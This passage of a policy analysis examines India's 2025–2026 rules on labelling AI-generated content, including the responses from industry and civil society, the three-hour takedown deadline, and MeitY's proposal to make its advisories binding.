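IAMAI told the ministry that checking the user's declaration on every post was neither technically feasible nor legally sound. Scale is part of the technical difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives 10 million uploads a day, 5% of them synthetic, and that its detector is right 95% of the time on both synthetic and genuine uploads. The detector would catch 475,000 of the 500,000 synthetic uploads, but it would also flag 475,000 of the 9.5 million genuine ones, so half of its flags would be wrong. Real detectors may do better or worse, but when most uploads are genuine,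 even a small error rate produces many false labels.

User declarations would help identify AI content from honest users, but fraudsters have every reason to lie. Nishith Desai Associates noted that the draft had no penalty for users who made false declarations or none at all. Labels would therefore tend to end up on harmless content, and viewers might trust an unlabelled fake more than they would have without the system. DSCI cited unnamed studies that found visible labels could cause confusion or misplaced trust.

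DSCI's legal objection was that checking posts before publication amounts to pre-screening, which may conflict with safe harbour and with the Supreme Court's reading of "actual knowledge" in *Shreya Singhal*. AIC had made a similar argument about monitoring in 2022. The conflict is less direct here, because the Court was concerned with when a company must take down unlawful content, while rule 4(1A) is about labelling content that is often lawful. But MeitY also wanted platforms to ensure that no unlabelled SGI appeared, and a platform unsure about a video might refuse to publish it.

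The draft does not specify when a platform "becomes aware" of unlabelled SGI. If a user flags a video as AI-generated, the platform might count as aware at once, or only after it has investigated and confirmed the claim. Nishith Desai Associates thought the text supported either reading. The difference matters a great deal to a company that receives many mistaken or malicious complaints.

Some civil society groups thought that labels and declarations would achieve too little, even if they worked. IT for Change (2025), an Indian research and advocacy group, argued that they were inadequate given how fast synthetic content spreads, and therefore asked for additional due diligence. A platform can label a video as synthetic and still recommend it to a million more people. WITNESS considered the framework too "platform-centric" to produce real transparency or accountability. A social network often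 receives a file only after several people and programs have handled it, so its label depends on information that others may already have removed.

### Whether existing law was enough

IAMAI argued that the Information Technology Act, the IT Rules and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's new penal code, already covered synthetic content, so separate duties could duplicate existing ones and lead to inconsistent enforcement. The government's own statements partly support this. In February 2024, the government told the Rajya Sabha that the IT Rules already required companies to remove a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person depicted. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) also pointed to a 2025 government report that found existing law sufficient, according to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*.

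The industry's objection is strongest on Rule 2(1A). The word "information" in the IT Rules very probably covered deepfakes already, because the 24-hour duty would otherwise make no sense. DSCI asked MeitY to reconsider the clause or clarify it with examples.

The existing rules mostly apply after someone has complained or an authority has ordered a takedown, by which time a fake may have reached many people. Labels would inform viewers from the start and would also cover lawful content that nobody has grounds to remove. Before the draft, only the advisories had included anything similar. IAMAI's claim that the law already covered every aspect of the problem was therefore too broad, but its doubts about whether labels would work remain unanswered.

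The IFF called the draft "well-intentioned but dangerously expansive" and warned of censorship and privacy violations. WITNESS quoted Apar Gupta, the IFF's founder director, as recommending that MeitY withdraw the draft. IT for Change agreed with IAMAI that the IT Rules were the wrong place to govern AI, but for nearly the opposite reason. It wanted a comprehensive framework that went beyond those rules.

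Rule 3(3) applies only to intermediaries, and SFLC.in argued that a generative AI service is not one because it composes its own output. If so, the rule would not bind many of the companies whose tools make synthetic content. MeitY could not fix this by amending the rules, and Parliament would have to amend the Act.

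## The February 2026 rules and what the government changed

On 10 February 2026, MeitY notified its final rules on AI-generated content, which took effect ten days later. It dropped the 10% label and exempted routine editing, as the industry had asked, but kept the checks on user declarations, which IAMAI had called infeasible. It also gave companies 3 hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful content of any kind, a change that was not in the draft. In March it proposed a second amendment, which would require companies to follow its advisories.

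### The draft and the final rules compared

The table compares the October draft with the final text, which MeitY published in the official Gazette. The last column lists the industry's main requests and their outcomes.

| Point | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 | Industry request and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of SGI | Any information made or altered by computer that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true" | Only audio, images and video that appear real and depict a person or event convincingly | Cover only harmful or misleading content: partly granted |
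| Routine edits | No exemption | Exempt if they do not materially change the meaning | Exempt them: granted |
| Size of label | At least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of the audio | "Prominent" and easy to notice; a notice at the start of audio | Drop the 10% minimum: granted |
| Metadata | An alternative to the label, but itself visible or audible | Required as well as the label, "to the extent technically feasible" | Use machine-readable markers instead of visible labels: partly granted |
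| User declarations | Large platforms must ask users and check the answers | Essentially unchanged | Drop the checks: refused |
| Liability | Knowingly permitting or promoting unlabelled SGI, or failing to act on it, is a due diligence failure | Essentially unchanged | Require takedowns only on "actual knowledge": refused |

The definition of SGI changed most. Content now counts as SGI only if it depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable" from the real thing. This excludes text, and probably also a realistic AI picture of an empty beach, which shows neither a person nor an event. The *Summary Note* (2026) by the Indian law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas describes the final version as clarifying an ambiguous definition.

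MeitY also listed three exemptions. The first covers good-faith editing, including "colour adjustment" and "noise reduction", the two examples Aryan quoted from IAMAI's filing. The second covers documents, presentations, training materials and research outputs, unless the result is a false document. The third covers using a computer solely to improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability, as long as this does not alter any material part of the original. Subtitles clearly qualify. A speech dubbed into Tamil in an AI copy of the speaker's voice is harder to classify, because the dubbing replaces the original audio.

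The definition still doesn't require harm or an intention to deceive, so an advertisement with a photorealistic AI-generated family needs a label. MeitY also didn't exempt broadcasters and publishers, although AVIA had asked for an exemption in *Proposed Amendments to the Information Technology* (2025). A film scene with a realistic computer-generated riot could therefore still need a label.

The day after notifying the rules, MeitY published an FAQ. According to India TV (2026), MeitY said AI-assisted educational content and technical changes needed no label if they misrepresented nothing. A plain-language account based on the FAQ describes SGI as realistic media that "may deceive viewers". This is narrower than the rule, which has no such condition. A company that relied on the FAQ would have a reasonable defence, but a court would apply the rule.

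Without a set percentage for label size, companies have more freedom in designing labels but less certainty that a label is large enough. MeitY gave way on metadata by requiring it only where technically possible, but it also made the rule stricter, because toolmakers must now use both a label and metadata in those cases. MeitY again named no technical standard, although BSA had recommended C2PA.

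The February 2026 rules barely changed the duties on user declarations. MeitY also kept the explanation that left unclear how much checking is enough, so a platform that makes every reasonable check and still misses a fake faces the same uncertainty as under the draft.

MeitY kept the draft's protection for companies that remove content. The final text expressly covers removals that follow automated detection, but it still does not mention labelling.

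### Duties that were not in the draft

Under the draft, Rule 3(3) only required labels and metadata. In the final version, MeitY added a duty to use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing unlawful SGI. The rule lists several kinds:

- Child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent, and obscene or "vulgar" content.
- False documents and false electronic records.
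- Content that relates to preparing or procuring explosives, arms or ammunition.
- False depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive.

All other SGI needs a label. The fourth category will be difficult to apply, because whether a video is likely to deceive depends partly on whether it has a label. A realistic parody of a politician might fool many viewers without a label but almost nobody with a large one. A cautious company will probably block such a parody, as WITNESS worried would happen to satire. DSCI had objected that even checking posts before publication might amount to pre-screening, and blocking them goes further.

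The final rule also applies to more companies than the draft, which covered services with tools for making or altering SGI. The final version adds services that enable its "publication, transmission, sharing, or dissemination". Read literally, that could include any messaging app or video site. MeitY may have intended something narrower, because the required metadata must identify the system that created the content, and a site that only hosts a video may have no way of knowing that.

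Toolmakers must also warn users that, where the law allows it, the toolmaker may disclose an offender's identity to a victim who complains. Large platforms must now deploy automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and copies of content they have already removed. Previously they only had to "endeavour" to do so.

The shorter deadlines attracted the most attention. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* points out that they apply to all content, not only AI-generated posts.

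| Situation | Earlier limit | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or authorised government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Complaint seeking removal of certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit starts only with a court order or a reasoned written notice from an authorised officer, so it is consistent with the Supreme Court's reading of "actual knowledge". A police officer who sends such a notice must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general. MeitY added safeguards to the same clause in October 2025 to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable", according to Digital India, a government website. They had been in force for less than three months when MeitY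 removed most of the time companies had for checking notices against them.

AIC had argued in 2022 that even 72 hours was too short for most kinds of prohibited content, and companies now have 36. The two-hour limit is partly compatible with AIC's position, because it had accepted a very short deadline for sexual images shared without consent. But the limit also covers impersonation, where a moderator may need to work out whether an account is a fraud or an obvious joke.

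### Reactions to the February rules

Dawn's *India tightens grip on social media with new 3-hour takedown rule* (2026) said that the deadline could be hard for Meta, YouTube and X to meet. Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer at the Indian firm Panag & Babu, called removal within three hours "practically impossible" and said that the rule "assumes no application of mind", according to PPC Land.

The second criticism is stronger. A large platform with staff on duty around the clock can delete a post in minutes once it has decided to. Deciding takes longer, because someone has to read the order, check that the officer had authority, and judge whether the post breaks the law cited. Hairsine (2026), in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*, notes that authorities can order the removal of content that is illegal under any Indian law. A company that wrongly refuses may lose safe harbour,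 while one that wrongly complies usually loses only a user's post, so with three hours to decide, most will comply. A small company without night staff may be unable to meet the deadline at all.

Companies had only ten days to prepare, which Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas called "an aggressive timeline". DSCI had asked MeitY to phase labelling in. The complaint about short notice is weaker for labels and declarations, which companies had known about since October, than for the deadlines and the blocking duty. MeitY also seems to have been in some hurry. Its *Corrigenda* (2026), issued six days after the rules took effect, corrected two passages that cited the code of criminal procedure but not the penal code.

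Officials used the published questions and answers to respond to the concerns about over-labelling. MeitY's plain-language account lists the new deadlines but gives no reason for them.

By the autumn, free-speech groups were complaining about how much content was being removed. SFLC.in's *Joint Representation Demanding Accountability and Transparency in Content Restrictions in India* invited people to sign letters to MeitY, Meta and X about a growing number of takedowns and account restrictions. The group objected to automated enforcement, a lack of stated reasons and limited human review. It did not attribute the increase to the February deadlines, and the platforms' own policies may account for some of it. Still, one would expect the new rules to make removal faster and more automated.

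### The second amendment and the force of advisories

On 30 March 2026, less than six weeks after the rules took effect, MeitY published a draft second amendment to the IT Rules. Its most important clause for companies is rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries, as part of due diligence, to comply with any written clarification, advisory, direction, standard operating procedure, code of practice or guideline from MeitY on how to carry out their duties. A company that ignores an advisory can currently argue in court that it met the underlying rule in some other way, but under rule 3(4) ignoring the advisory would itself be a breach.

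MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), the notice published with the draft, calls the changes "clarificatory and procedural". That is hard to accept for rule 3(4). In March 2024 Vaishnaw defended the advisory on AI models by saying it was not binding, and the new rule would remove that defence for any future advisory.

The draft does limit advisories, which would have to state their legal basis, specify which companies they cover and what those companies must do, and be consistent with the Act and the IT Rules. The permission requirement of March 2024 would probably have failed these conditions, since MeitY had cited no provision that allowed it. But the draft provides no check on an advisory before it takes effect. A company that thought an advisory unlawful would have to disobey it, risk its safe harbour, and hope that a court agreed.

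MeitY's best legal argument is probably that section 79 already requires intermediaries to follow government guidelines. However, the section refers to guidelines that the government "prescribes", and in Indian statutes that word normally means setting something out in rules. This supports CCG's objection that rule 3(4) exceeds the ministry's powers.

The draft's other main change concerns news. Part III of the IT Rules sets standards for digital publishers and gives a committee of officials a role in enforcing them. At present the committee hears complaints that publishers and their industry bodies have not resolved. MeitY proposed to let it also consider matters that the ministry refers to it, and to extend the government's oversight powers to news and current affairs content posted by ordinary users.

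This clause drew much of the criticism. Human Rights Watch called for immediate withdrawal. It argued that the government could treat ordinary people who comment on the news like registered publishers, and that these people would censor themselves. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) also asked MeitY to withdraw the draft immediately. The Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, demanded "unconditional withdrawal", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and rights groups, warned that such measures could undermine trust in digital services without adequate legal safeguards and transparency.

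AIC does not appear to have commented publicly on either the February rules or the second amendment. It may have sent MeitY a submission on the second amendment that is not public, because MeitY promised not to disclose submissions "to any one at any stage". The promise may encourage frank comments, but it prevents the public from comparing what companies asked for with what they get.

### The proposal for a continuous label

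On 21 April, MeitY added a proposed change to the labelling rule it had notified in February. Instead of "prominent visibility", the rule would require a "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label "throughout the duration of the content", as quoted by the Deccan Chronicle. ThePrint explained that a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough.

MeitY first set a deadline of 14 April for comments on the second amendment, then moved it to 29 April. It extended the deadline again, to 7 May, so that people could respond to the new clause, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology extended consultation*. That gave them 16 days to comment on the label.

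Under the proposal, companies would lose some of the flexibility they gained in February, though the 10% minimum would not return. A small caption in the corner might be enough if it stayed readable throughout the video. The change is sensible because people often repost a few seconds of a video, which can leave out a label shown only at the start. A continuous label would remain in the clip unless someone cropped it out. Audio has the same problem, but MeitY limited the change to visual displays, so a fake recording would still need only a notice at the beginning.

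MeitY also did not propose changing Rule 4(1A), which requires large platforms to label synthetic content that their users declare. A video made with a platform's own AI tool might therefore need a continuous label, but for a video made elsewhere, the platform could argue that a notice beside the player was enough.

### Developments up to December 2026

MeitY does not appear to have notified either rule 3(4) or the continuous label by early December 2026. The label was only a proposal in the spring, although IAPP's wording suggests that it was already compulsory. In August, The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) presented the deadline as a new proposal, but it had been law since 20 February.

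On 22 August, Hindustan Times quoted a government official as saying that MeitY might notify rule 3(4) separately from the rest of the draft. Rule 3(4), the clause that matters most to companies, would make the ministry's advisories binding. Notifying it separately would let the ministry do this without first settling the dispute over the clause on news posted by ordinary users, which had caused much of the public opposition.

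Meanwhile, MeitY kept issuing advisories. In October, Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reported one that also called for labels, added context and user awareness campaigns. Few people would object to an awareness campaign, but under rule 3(4) a company might have to run one to keep its safe harbour. The December advisory could help users because it asks platforms to pass on government takedown notices to them, including the action taken and the alleged violation. Hindustan Times noted, however, that it does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, a separate power in the Act. The effect of binding advisories on free speech would therefore depend heavily on what MeitY puts in them.

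A larger change may follow. On 4 November, Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported that the government was considering ending blanket safe harbour for social media companies that use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress posts. A senior official argued that such a company "is no longer just a pipeline". Only peer-to-peer messaging services that do not interfere with content would be exempt. In 2022 AIC had warned that advance censorship might count as selecting or modifying content and so endanger safe harbour. The official applied a similar idea to the ranking systems that platforms chose to build.

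Officials told Business Standard that the talks were preliminary and that the change would need an amendment to the Act and a consultation. They also wanted to let people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes of themselves, because most such removals required a police complaint or court order. But the February rules already give platforms two hours to act on a complaint about impersonation or morphed images, so either the officials overlooked this procedure or it is not working well.

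SFLC.in (2026) responded two days later with a statement on the possible loss of safe harbour. Citing The Indian Express, it said the discussions also covered greater oversight of social media and advance notice to the government about products. Advance notice would be less strict than the permission MeitY demanded for AI models in March 2024, but it would again involve the ministry before a product reached users.
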